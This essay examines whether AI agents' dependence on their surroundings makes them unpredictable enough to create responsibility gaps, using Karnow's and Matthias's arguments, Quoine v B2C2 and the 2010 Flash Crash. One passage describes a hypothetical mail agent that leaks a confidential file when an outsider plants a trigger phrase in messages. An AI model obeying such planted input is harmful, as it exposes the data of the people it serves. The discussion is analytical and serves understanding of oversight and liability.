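# Unpredictable behaviour of AI agents that comes from their surroundings rather than from the model

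## The responsibility gap argument and the role it gives to a machine's surroundings

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers and lawyers have worried about such gaps since the 1990s, at first because of robots and networked software. They now worry mostly about AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting on a computer or in the physical world with little supervision. The argument for a gap usually starts from unpredictability. It holds that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and that nobody can foresee or control what some of these machines will do.

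A machine can be unpredictable because nobody understands its insides, or because its behaviour depends on what it meets in use, such as web pages, users and other programs. Some writers on AI and responsibility think this dependence on surroundings would make a machine unpredictable even if scientists understood it completely. The idea predates today's agents. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow built a legal argument on it in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), and the programmer turned philosopher Andreas Matthias made it a large part of his argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which introduced that phrase.

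### Models, agents and interpretability

A model is a trained neural network, which consists of a large set of numbers called weights and the arithmetic that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights using many examples, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on moral responsibility, therefore describes such models as probabilistic input-output mechanisms.

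On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program supplies an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line. The model's output names a tool and how to use it. The program carries out that request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Many agents also save notes, which the program later adds to the model's input. The definition in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) lists tools, lasting memory, planning over several steps and self-correction, with other agents as optional.

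Let $f$ be the model and $x_t$ its input at step $t$, so that $f(x_t)$ is a distribution over possible actions. The program draws one action, $a_t$, carries it out, and receives a result, $o_t$. The next input, $x_{t+1}$, is $x_t$ with $a_t$ and $o_t$ added. The results come from the agent's surroundings, meaning everything outside the model that supplies its inputs or receives its actions. "System" means the agent together with its tools, memory, users and surroundings, and any other agents it deals with.

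In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Students, collaborators and journalists write much of what the model reads. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but occasional checks of overall patterns would be too coarse to protect, for example, a confidential result.

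The model in this loop is opaque, which means that anyone with access can inspect its weights, but the weights do not show why a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability research tries to remove this opacity by explaining a model's behaviour through what happens inside the network. For instance, researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a particular concept, then alter those patterns and check whether the output changes as their explanation implies.

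### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of responsibility require that a person had control over what she did and knew what she was doing. Matthias, following the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts. Negligence law's counterpart to the knowledge condition is reasonable foreseeability, the test of what a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected as a possible result.

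These conditions are fairly easy to apply to an ordinary machine. In Matthias's account, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the device will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. An owner who burns down her house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because exploding isn't part of a candle's normal use. Sometimes neither is to blame, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to travel between the planets, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society then covers the cost through taxes or insurance.

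A responsibility gap is supposed to be more troubling than that, and it also differs from an ordinary excuse. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* uses the term so that no gap arises when someone causes harm while incapacitated, even though that person lacked control and so is not morally responsible.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility depends only on the two conditions. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the first premise of the argument for a gap is false. Karnow and Matthias both assume something closer to the traditional view of responsibility.

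### An air traffic network with many authors

Karnow was a former federal prosecutor who practised computer law in San Francisco. When he wrote, an "intelligent agent" was a small program that one computer sent to run on another, to find information or book a flight. He expected such programs to become far more capable and to work in large, shifting groups. He illustrated what this would mean for the courts with Alef, an imagined network that directs air traffic over a region and its airports.

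Alef has no single author. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of its programs, and pilots wrote others for their own planes. More come from control towers, weather stations and Alef's own software, which can write new routines. The programs run on aircraft, on airport vehicles, in satellites and in control centres, and they join and leave the network all the time. Because the mix of programs and data changes, Alef may send a jet over one way point today and a different one tomorrow, even though the two arrivals look identical to a person. Forcing it to route both jets the same way would defeat its purpose.

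Karnow then describes ways Alef could fail. Its software might mistake a plane's sudden loss of height in a near miss for a sign of fuel trouble. Proximity warnings go off long before a collision is close, so the software might discount them and route traffic nearer to obstacles than it should. Competing demands for memory might cut the link to an aircraft at a critical moment. Engineers could correct each of these faults with a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance between planes that no program may override, but they would know which rule to write only after the fault had appeared. Karnow thinks that writing enough rules to prevent every fault in advance would destroy the flexibility that made people want Alef, though he concedes that this is a matter of degree. That is a large concession, because a network with a few firm limits might lose very little of its usefulness.

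Karnow argues that nobody can foresee the faults because nobody knows the full context in which the programs run. Each programmer knows only one program, and each operator knows only one installation. People hand the work to such a network because they cannot manage that much complexity themselves. For any one program in Alef, all the other programs are part of its surroundings.

Karnow describes a similar real case, a hard-drive controller of the mid-1990s that worked well in most circumstances but sometimes corrupted data under new operating systems such as IBM's OS/2 Warp. He concludes that no reasonable person would have predicted the failure, so there is no ground for holding either maker liable. But he notes in a footnote that engineers had discovered a flaw in the chip in 1994 and written a software patch for it, which the latest version of OS/2 disabled. The failure looks more predictable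 given that somebody knew about the flaw and somebody knew, or could have found out, what the new operating system disabled.

A claimant in an American injury case has to prove both cause in fact and proximate cause. Cause in fact means roughly that the harm would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Proximate cause is a narrower test that courts use to decide which causes in fact carry liability, and it depends largely on reasonable foreseeability. Sometimes another event comes between the defendant's act and the harm. For example, a contractor lays a weak foundation, an earthquake shakes the building, and a loose brick kills a pedestrian. The contractor is liable unless the court thinks the earthquake was unforeseeable enough to count as a superseding cause.

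Karnow argues that Alef's misjudgements should have the same legal effect as the earthquake. Everyone expects software to fail somehow, but as he reads the law, people are liable only if they should have foreseen the type of harm that results. He argues that nobody could have foreseen Alef's particular misjudgement, so courts should treat it as a superseding cause, like the unexpected fog or storms for which they have excused defendants. He adds that with so many short-lived programs acting at once, a judge could not single out any of them as the legal cause, and he proposes that an insurance-like registry compensate the victims instead.

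This reasoning conflates the type of harm with the particular misjudgement that led to it. A collision between two planes is an obvious risk of bad air traffic control, whatever errors lead to it. If foreseeing that type of harm is enough for liability, Alef's makers foresaw enough to be liable.

Karnow's argument depends little on opacity. He grants that the operators of trained neural networks usually do not know the internal weights, but he finds that such networks pose no serious difficulty for the courts. Operators know what a network is for and where its limits lie, and a claimant can trace the damage back to the people who trained or misused it. With Alef, by contrast, he writes that the problem of liability will remain even if the law comes to realise that networks of agents "are not mysterious black boxes".

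He also does not think that testing could make up for the missing knowledge, even when every line of the software is known. He borrows a calculation from the writer Lauren Wiener. A program with twenty commands, which a user may call in any order and repeat, has 400 possible sequences of two commands and $20^{10}$, about ten trillion, of ten. At one test per second, the sequences of ten alone would take some 300,000 years. The calculation covers only one program, running on one reliable machine and receiving no data from strangers' programs.

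Karnow attributed part of the unpredictability he forecast to the programs themselves. He followed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in expecting useful AI to reason by analogy, with an element of chance, and believed that the same process that produced its good answers would occasionally produce a bizarre one. He regarded such failures as inherent in these programs, which means Alef would be somewhat erratic even in a quiet sky. But he found the same legal difficulty in the hard-drive case, which involves no analogies or chance, so his argument from many parties does not depend on Hofstadter's view.

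The argument may not be specific to AI, though. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations already produce harms for which no individual is to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the supposed gap with AI reduces either to this problem or to the familiar puzzle of how a group can be responsible. If so, Alef is an instance of an old problem, though it involves more participants and leaves less time to react.

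The worry has persisted. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) still thought that negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) would probably not reach the companies that sell or use autonomous robots, although he now speculated about how ordinary tort law might come to apply. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it becomes ineffective. A recent article on the website AIhub nearly restates the Alef argument by arguing that an agent's actions result from an interaction between training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs, and that no individual actor fully controls that interaction.

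### Machines that learn while they work

Matthias reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the machine that learns. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator usually meets that condition.
3. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while it is in use, so neither its design nor the operator's commands settle what it will do.
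4. Human supervision often cannot make up the difference. The machine may work too fast, it may have information that the supervisor lacks, or the cost of an expert to watch it may remove the reason for having it.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs that people can check in full cannot explore planets or control heavy traffic.

So nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and this class is called the responsibility gap.

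Much of his argument rests on examples. In one, he returns to the Mars vehicle, which now steers itself. After it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it later records a similar image, the software checks the stored estimate and steers around the terrain if the earlier crossing was hard. The vehicle again falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and free of mistakes, and that the choice that led to the fall was based on records the vehicle added to its database after it reached Mars.

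The other main example is an elevator system in an office tower. To shorten waiting times, it uses neural networks and reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. One day it leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the method will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted what the elevator would do that morning, because the elevator had altered its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Matthias stresses that such mistakes are not defects in the ordinary sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors and its creator must therefore permit them.

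Matthias's own story of the sandstorm invites an obvious reply. If nobody was to blame for the vehicle that a technician steered into a hole, and society simply bore the loss, it is unclear why the self-steering vehicle is a new kind of problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, provided that the builders took all reasonable precautions, and the same could hold for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for such systems, so the reply assumes what is in dispute. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, but it also implies that better standards might narrow the gap, whereas Matthias saw the gap as built into the machines. He had not softened his view by 2023, when he spoke in The Irish Times'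 *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* of a gap widening into a "responsibility abyss".

### Unreadable networks and control that passes to the environment

Matthias places his examples within a history of programming in which the programmer steadily loses control. At first she writes every instruction and can inspect the machine's memory at any moment. With logic-based languages she no longer dictates the order in which the program works, though she can still read and correct its facts and rules. With neural networks she can read only the weights, and with reinforcement learning those weights keep changing after delivery. In genetic programming she no longer writes the program that does the job, because simulated evolution produces it. Finally, an autonomous agent works out of her sight, and she may not hear of a fault until long after it happened.

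This history runs together two losses that have different causes. The first is opacity. People can feed a neural network test inputs and watch what comes out, but they cannot look up what it has stored or, which Matthias thinks even more important, see what is missing from it. The second comes from the operating environment, whose influence over the machine grows as the creator's shrinks, so that the programmer in effect "transfers part of his control over the product to the environment". The machine will meet a great many people and situations, and typically nobody can predict or control their effect on it, except statistically. Matthias sets that exception aside in a footnote as no use for questions of responsibility.

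His own cases show that opacity and unpredictable surroundings can occur separately. The program he describes for finding lung cancer cells in microscope images is close to a pure case of opacity. Its surroundings are a stream of slides, and a doctor would most like to know which features of a cell mislead it. The Mars vehicle is close to the opposite. Its memory holds pictures and difficulty estimates that an engineer could open after the accident, and she might well find the record that misled it. She could not have found that record before launch, because it did not exist yet. The elevator has both problems. Its network is unreadable, and even a person who could read it would have to know about next week's conference on the 34th floor to predict what the elevator will do.

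Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish unpredictability from opacity, listing them as separate features of learning systems. They doubt that explainable AI would close the responsibility gap by itself. Even if a very complex system is open to scrutiny in principle, it might be so only after the event, to a few specialists, and over a long time. They also argue that explanation is not always needed to assign blame. A military commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that nobody can predict may be to blame for the civilians it kills, however opaque the weapon is. This example also counts against Matthias's argument, which implies that nobody would be culpable in such a case.

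A more recent paper, *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), makes this point about today's AI agents. It argues that interpreting a component can explain why the agent chose a certain action at a certain step, but not why the whole run failed. The claim is about explaining failures after they happen with existing methods, and predicting them would require more.

The elevator's weights change as it works, so even a perfect reading of its network could be out of date days later. Many of today's agents use models whose weights stay the same throughout their use, while the input changes as the conversation lengthens, saved notes accumulate and tools return new results. In this they are closer to the Mars vehicle, which has a fixed program and a growing store of records. Because the weights stay the same, an interpretability researcher could study, before release, the same function $f$ that will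 run afterwards.

Suppose an interpretability researcher could say, for any input $x$, how likely each of an agent's actions is, and why. She would still not know what a stranger's e-mail, an edited web page or another company's agent will add to the input at the fortieth step, and those additions will affect every later step. Matthias's conclusion that there is a responsibility gap would then hold only if this remaining ignorance both kept people from foreseeing the agent's conduct and was of a kind that excuses them.

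## What it means to understand a program and still not predict what it will do

A person can understand a program completely and still be unable to say what it will do tomorrow, because she does not know what inputs it will receive. The maker of a pocket calculator knows what it will display for every sum but not which sums its owner will enter, and nobody calls calculators unpredictable for that reason. The claim that surroundings make AI agents unpredictable can excuse someone only if it means more than that the agents' inputs are not known in advance.

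### Two rules and one sequence of events

Let $f$ be the model, as before, and suppose for simplicity that it always chooses the same action for the same input. The surroundings also follow a rule, $g$. It takes the agent's action and the present state of the outside world, $w_t$, and yields the result, $o_t$:

$$a_t = f(x_t), \qquad o_t = g(a_t, w_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The state $w_t$ covers everything other people and programs have done up to that point, including their responses to the agent.

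The agent and its surroundings act in turn. An agent that is booking a flight sends a search to a travel site, the site returns a list, the agent picks a fare, and the site reports that the fare has gone. Somebody who knows the agent's rule $f$ completely can say what the agent would do after each possible reply. If each reply could take only two forms, 40 steps would allow $2^{40}$ different sequences of replies, about 1.1 trillion. She could work out the agent's response to every one of them, but she could not work out from $f$ alone which sequence will occur.

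An agent's actions affect what it receives next, whereas a calculator starts afresh with each sum. An odd reply at the third step changes the agent's fourth action, which may change the fourth reply. Knowing how the surroundings respond ($g$) as well as how the program does ($f$) would help a great deal, but in a chaotic system a tiny error in the assumed starting state can grow until the forecast is useless. Most agents also draw their actions at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs in identical surroundings can differ.

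### Four kinds of prediction

How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Take the research group leader whose agent handles her mail.

- An exact prediction says in advance which particular actions a system will take, for example that the agent will turn down a certain journalist on Tuesday.
- A statistical prediction says how often a kind of behaviour will occur, for example that the agent will turn down one in fifty of the requests she would have accepted.
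- A prediction by kind says that harm of a certain kind may occur, without saying when or how. "It may leak a confidential result" is one.
- A guaranteed limit says that a system cannot do a certain thing, whatever input it receives. The agent might be unable to send mail outside the university because the mail program refuses all such requests from it.

These need very different amounts of knowledge about the surroundings. An exact prediction needs the actual inputs, in order. A statistical prediction needs only their frequencies. If $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ turns up in use, and $f(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the model responds to it with behaviour $B$, then the overall rate of that behaviour is

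$$P(B) = \sum_x P(x)\, f(B \mid x).$$

With a perfect theory of the model, we could predict how likely an agent is to take an action when it receives a given input. To predict how often it will take that action, we also need to know how often the input occurs. We have to learn that from the place where the agent works, and it can change without any change in the model. Suppose a mail agent forwards a confidential file half the time when a message contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise. If one message in 10,000 contains the phrase, the agent leaks the file once in 20,000 messages on average. If an outsider learns the phrase and puts it in every message she sends, the agent will leak the file in response to about half of them.

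A prediction by kind requires even less knowledge. The predictor only needs to know that some input leads to the harm and that such an input could plausibly arrive. Someone who understood $f$ could search for such inputs without knowing how common they are.

A guaranteed limit may require no knowledge of the surroundings. If there is no $x$ for which $f$ chooses a certain action, no website, user or rival program can cause that action. Language models seldom have such limits themselves, because they usually give almost every token some probability, however small. In practice, a limit on an agent comes from the ordinary program that carries out its requests. But limiting what the agent does is not enough to limit what happens. For example, an agent that cannot write to anyone outside the university can still send the secret to a colleague who passes it on.

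### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak form of the claim about surroundings runs as follows.

1. What an agent does over a whole run depends on its model and on the inputs that its surroundings supply.
2. Complete knowledge of the model settles how the agent would respond to each possible input, or how likely each response is. It does not settle which inputs will arrive.
3. When an agent works among strangers, nobody knows in advance all the inputs that will arrive, and the unknown ones make a difference to what it does.
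4. So complete knowledge of the model does not make exact prediction possible.

The strong form accepts all of this and adds two steps.

5. Without knowing the inputs, nobody can say how often the agent will misbehave, what kinds of harm it may do, or what it cannot do.
6. So complete knowledge of the model makes none of the four kinds of prediction possible.

The weak form is true of nearly any agent that reads mail or web pages, and fails only in closed settings, such as a test that replays recorded inputs. But it is also true of the calculator, and of a car whose maker does not know where its owner will drive. The strong form would be serious if true, but it is false as a general claim because step 5 overlooks guaranteed limits that hold for every input. Somebody could still defend a more modest version, that agents in open surroundings mostly have no useful limits, no stable failure rates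 and no foreseeable kinds of harm. One can test that only by examining particular systems.

The responsibility gap argument depends on something close to the strong form. Karnow and Matthias mostly argue from the failure of exact prediction, but a person who can foresee the kind of harm, or impose a limit that rules it out, has something to act on even if she can't predict what the machine will do at a given moment.

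### Explaining an event and foreseeing it

After an accident, investigators can read the inputs the agent received at each step, provided it kept a log. They do not need the rule $g$ that produced those inputs. If the program is deterministic, they can feed the recorded inputs back in and watch it take the same actions again. They can therefore explain what the program did using only $f$ and the log, but predicting it in advance would also require knowing inputs that the program had not yet received.

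A complete explanation of an event doesn't show that anybody could have foreseen it. People can also predict events without being able to explain them, as when an insurer predicts roughly how many houses will burn down next year but can't explain any particular fire. So whether or not investigators can explain exactly why an agent deleted a database, that doesn't settle whether its owner should have expected it.

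A fair test of the two forms of the claim requires accidents involving programs that people can understand. Some accidents in automated trading are suitable because the programs are ordinary code and the exchanges keep precise records.

### A sale at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns two companies whose programs traded with each other at night, while nobody was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges rely on market makers, traders who constantly offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Quoine did about 98% of the market making on its own exchange, using a program called the Quoter, which fetched prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them. B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market maker there. Its co-founder Maxime Boonen had written nearly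 all of its trading software.

Boonen's program was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input. It took the 20 best offers on the exchange, ignored very small ones, and calculated a price from the rest. With no usable offers, the calculation would have failed and stopped the program. Boonen wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he had it add an invented fallback offer to its internal list. The fallback price for selling one ether was 10 bitcoin, while the market rate at the time of the accident was about 0.04. He had started with a number close to infinity, later used a general figure that worked out at about 50, and settled on 10 in June 2016.

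The events come mostly from the trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), in which Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court reconstructed them minute by minute. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The Quoter could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. An alert should have reported the fault, but it was switched off. Over the next six days traders used up the orders that remained.

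By late evening on 19 April the list of orders was nearly empty. This affected customers who traded with borrowed ether, because the exchange's software valued their positions by the cost of buying the ether back from the orders then on offer. The software calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, could no longer cover their loans, so it began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.

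Pulsar's purchases started at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether and rose to 0.04233, which exhausted Quoine's old orders by 11:31 pm GMT. The software then bought from other traders at prices from 0.05 to 1. At 11:52 pm B2C2's program, which had no usable offers left to calculate from, placed sell orders at 9.99999 and 10. The exchange filled them because they were now the cheapest available. A minute later the exchange began closing out Tomita's position as well.

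B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when it would have received roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 because Quoine had not built in a check that a customer in this position could pay. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

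By the time of the trial, very little was left to explain. Experts for both sides had studied B2C2's code, and Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, accepted the other expert's description of how it set its prices. They disagreed about what they could infer from it about Boonen's intentions. The one real gap was that Thorley could not say exactly why some other traders' programs on the exchange had also raised their offers to as much as 25 times the usual rate.

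B2C2's programmer understood its code line by line, but no amount of studying it would have revealed that another company would bungle a password change in April 2017. This bears out the weak form of the claim, that someone can understand a program and still be unable to predict exactly what it will do.

Boonen was much better at predicting the kind of thing his program might do. He knew that the list of orders might become empty and that the program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin. He thought it unlikely that anyone would take the offer, but he chose a price at which B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone did. Thorley found that Boonen would also have been aware that somebody's error could lead to such a sale. But Boonen had not considered in any detail how the sale might come about, and he had never thought about customers with borrowed ether.

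One could have made a statistical prediction, but it would have been misleading. According to the appeal judgment, B2C2's program regularly sent out orders at its fallback prices, and under normal conditions nobody took them. The estimated chance of such an order being taken would therefore have been close to zero. From 13 April that estimate would have been useless, because the Quoter had stopped placing orders and conditions were no longer normal.

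The strong form of the claim fails in this case, most strikingly on guaranteed limits, because an effective limit would have been easy to add. As Thorley observed, a check on customers' balances would have let the exchange trade only the 13.5 bitcoin that Pulsar had. The check would have worked whatever price B2C2 asked, and its designer would not have needed to foresee the lost password, the empty order list or the fallback price. Boonen's program limited the quantity of ether it could offer in one order but not the bitcoin it could receive, because he regarded ether as the riskier currency and was protecting his own company.

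### What the programmer knew

Quoine defended the cancellation by arguing that the sales rested on a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A judge may also set a contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably. But no person knew about these contracts when the two programs made them. If courts considered only what people knew at 11:52 pm, this rule could never apply to a company that traded by computer.

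Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for four of the five judges, answered that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. He reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it up to do, so a court looking for the knowledge behind an output must look to the person who wrote the code. The relevant period runs from when the program was written to when the contract was made. Otherwise, a trader who discovered after writing the program that others were making a mistake could let it run and keep the profits.

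Some legal commentators had objected that this approach expects a programmer to know of a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority replied that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", and that the test is whether the programmer had a type of mistake in mind. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had written the program to exploit that. They found that he had not. They also held that Pulsar and Tomita's mistake was to believe that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

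In the terms used here, the majority rejected exact prediction as the test and adopted something like prediction by kind, but they did not apply it very firmly. They wrote that Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events, from the Quoter's trouble to the sales, which is nearly the detailed foresight they had just said was unnecessary. Their result may still be right, because one can foresee that someone might accept a strange price without knowing that only a mistaken person would.

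The majority's reliance on determinism also needs some care, because the judgment treats two different properties as one. It defines a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, then restates this as a program that does just what its programmer told it to do. A language model that always picks the most probable token would, at least in principle, give the same output every time, but nobody wrote its responses or chose them individually. The majority's reasoning from the output back to the programmer depends on the second property, since it relies on Boonen having typed in the number 10 and being able to say why.

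Lord Mance, a British judge on the panel, dissented. He thought the majority's approach required Quoine to show either that Boonen had foreseen these very trades, which was impossible, or that every conceivable trade at his price would have to be a mistake. Neither test took account of market conditions that night. A human trader who hears a price that makes no sense in current conditions can tell that something has gone wrong because she knows those conditions. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason why people should lose that protection because they had delegated the trading.

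Mance proposed to ask what any reasonable trader would have thought if she had known the circumstances. She would plainly have recognised a breakdown, since Boonen himself did as soon as he looked. Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, though a judge could have refused if B2C2's program had meanwhile sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

Mance's test is attractive because it requires no foresight. It relies on what people can easily see afterwards, which seems enough for deciding whether to reverse a transaction. It would not be enough for deciding whether someone should have prevented a harm, since what Boonen understood at breakfast could not have guided him the previous June. Quoine v B2C2 is a contract case about knowledge of another party's mistake. The judges had difficulty with the question of what people can foresee about software, but the case does not establish what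 a careful programmer has to foresee.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The second case is much larger, and its cause is still in dispute. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down over 4% since the previous day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. That September, the staffs of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline at length.

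At 2:32 pm a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The report did not name the seller, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The seller used a very simple program. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

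Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought some of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to each other. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the selling then raised the volume of trading, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

A little algebra shows how the outcome depends on the other traders. Let $s_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and $V_t$ the total that everyone trades. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to $k$ contracts of trading in all, as buyers pass it on, and that unrelated trading comes to $B$ contracts a minute. Then

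$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,V_t, \qquad V_t = B + k\,s_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.09\,B + 0.09\,k\,s_t.$$

If $k$ is below about 11, the sales settle down to a steady rate. If it is higher, they grow every minute until the order is complete or something interrupts the trading. The real market was far messier than this, but there too, reading the program was not enough to predict its sales. The code contains the 9% but not $k$, which depends on other people's programs and can change within an afternoon.

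By 2:45 pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the last seconds before the low point, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the staff report passage in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

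Many individual shares kept falling because ordinary buyers had withdrawn. The only offers left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted because they had to quote some price at all times. According to extracts on TraderPlanet from the staff report, investors who had asked to trade at whatever price was available sold shares for as little as a penny or bought them for as much as $100,000. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

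### The dispute over the cause

The staff report attributed the crash to a nervous market combined with the large automated sale. According to CNNMoney, Waddell & Reed answered that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. By the report's own figures, the program accounted for less than half of the more than 80,000 contracts, net, sold in those 13 minutes by investors who were reducing their holdings. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) disputed the key finding about the sale, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that some people in the business were also unconvinced.

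Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each trade and found that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When an offer to buy was nearly exhausted, their programs tended to take the last contracts at that price just before it moved, which hastened the move and left slower traders with the loss. This has little effect in a calm market, but it speeds up the movement when the market is already moving in one direction.

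In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders to shift the price without intending to carry them out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this against every order and cancellation in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond. They found a large build-up of sell orders of the type the government described, but these were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no measurable effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's trading was unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the staff report's explanation fitted the data. Even if his trading was a cause, they added, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that.

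Another possible cause is late market data. According to extracts from the staff report on TraderPlanet, data delays were not the primary factor, though they can influence what traders do. Aldrich and colleagues later reported a pattern that they say nobody had observed before. At about the time the crash began, trades in a large index fund started to appear on the public data feed with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover right afterwards. The delays may have made traders pull out because they could not trust the data, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays by overwhelming the reporting. Aldrich and colleagues left both explanations open.

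They also explained that the argument is so hard to settle because nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading and analysts do not have the specifications of the programs involved. That makes the Flash Crash a less clean test than Quoine v B2C2. Each firm presumably understood its own software, but no investigator had all of it. The obstacle was commercial secrecy, which is easier to overcome than the opacity of a neural network. With every program and every order, investigators might well have established the cause, but that would not have meant they could predict the crash.

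The seller could not have predicted exactly what would happen, because it knew its own rule but not how the rest of the market would respond. Aldrich and colleagues go further and suggest that any of the millions of actions in the market that day might have started the slide.

The pause that halted the E-mini's fall was already in place before the crash. The Institute for Financial Markets describes its purpose as preventing a chain of automatic sales in which each one lowers the price and sets off the next. The exchange's engineers had therefore anticipated this kind of harm, though they did not know who would start it. After the crash, a joint advisory committee to the two regulators wanted to build on such foresight. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it favoured requiring trading firms to show that they had worked out how a program would behave in a range of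 highly volatile scenarios. Firms that understand their code can work out what it would do in a given scenario, so the requirement is useful if somebody thinks of the right scenarios.

Nobody had a usable rate for flash crashes, because nothing quite like this one had happened before. Aldrich and colleagues later built a simulation in which the probability of another crash depends on the number of fast traders who use up standing offers relative to the number of ordinary investors. If that relationship is real, regulators could monitor this ratio and estimate the probability of a crash without knowing any firm's code. The evidence is thin so far, because the researchers designed the model to explain a single crash.

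Guaranteed limits were possible for parts of the system, but none of them could have ruled out a crash. A minimum price in the selling program would have stopped that program from selling below the minimum, whatever other traders did. It would not have kept the market from falling, because other investors were selling too. The exchange's pause applied to everyone trading in the E-mini market, but not to other markets, and it is not certain that the pause caused the price to recover.

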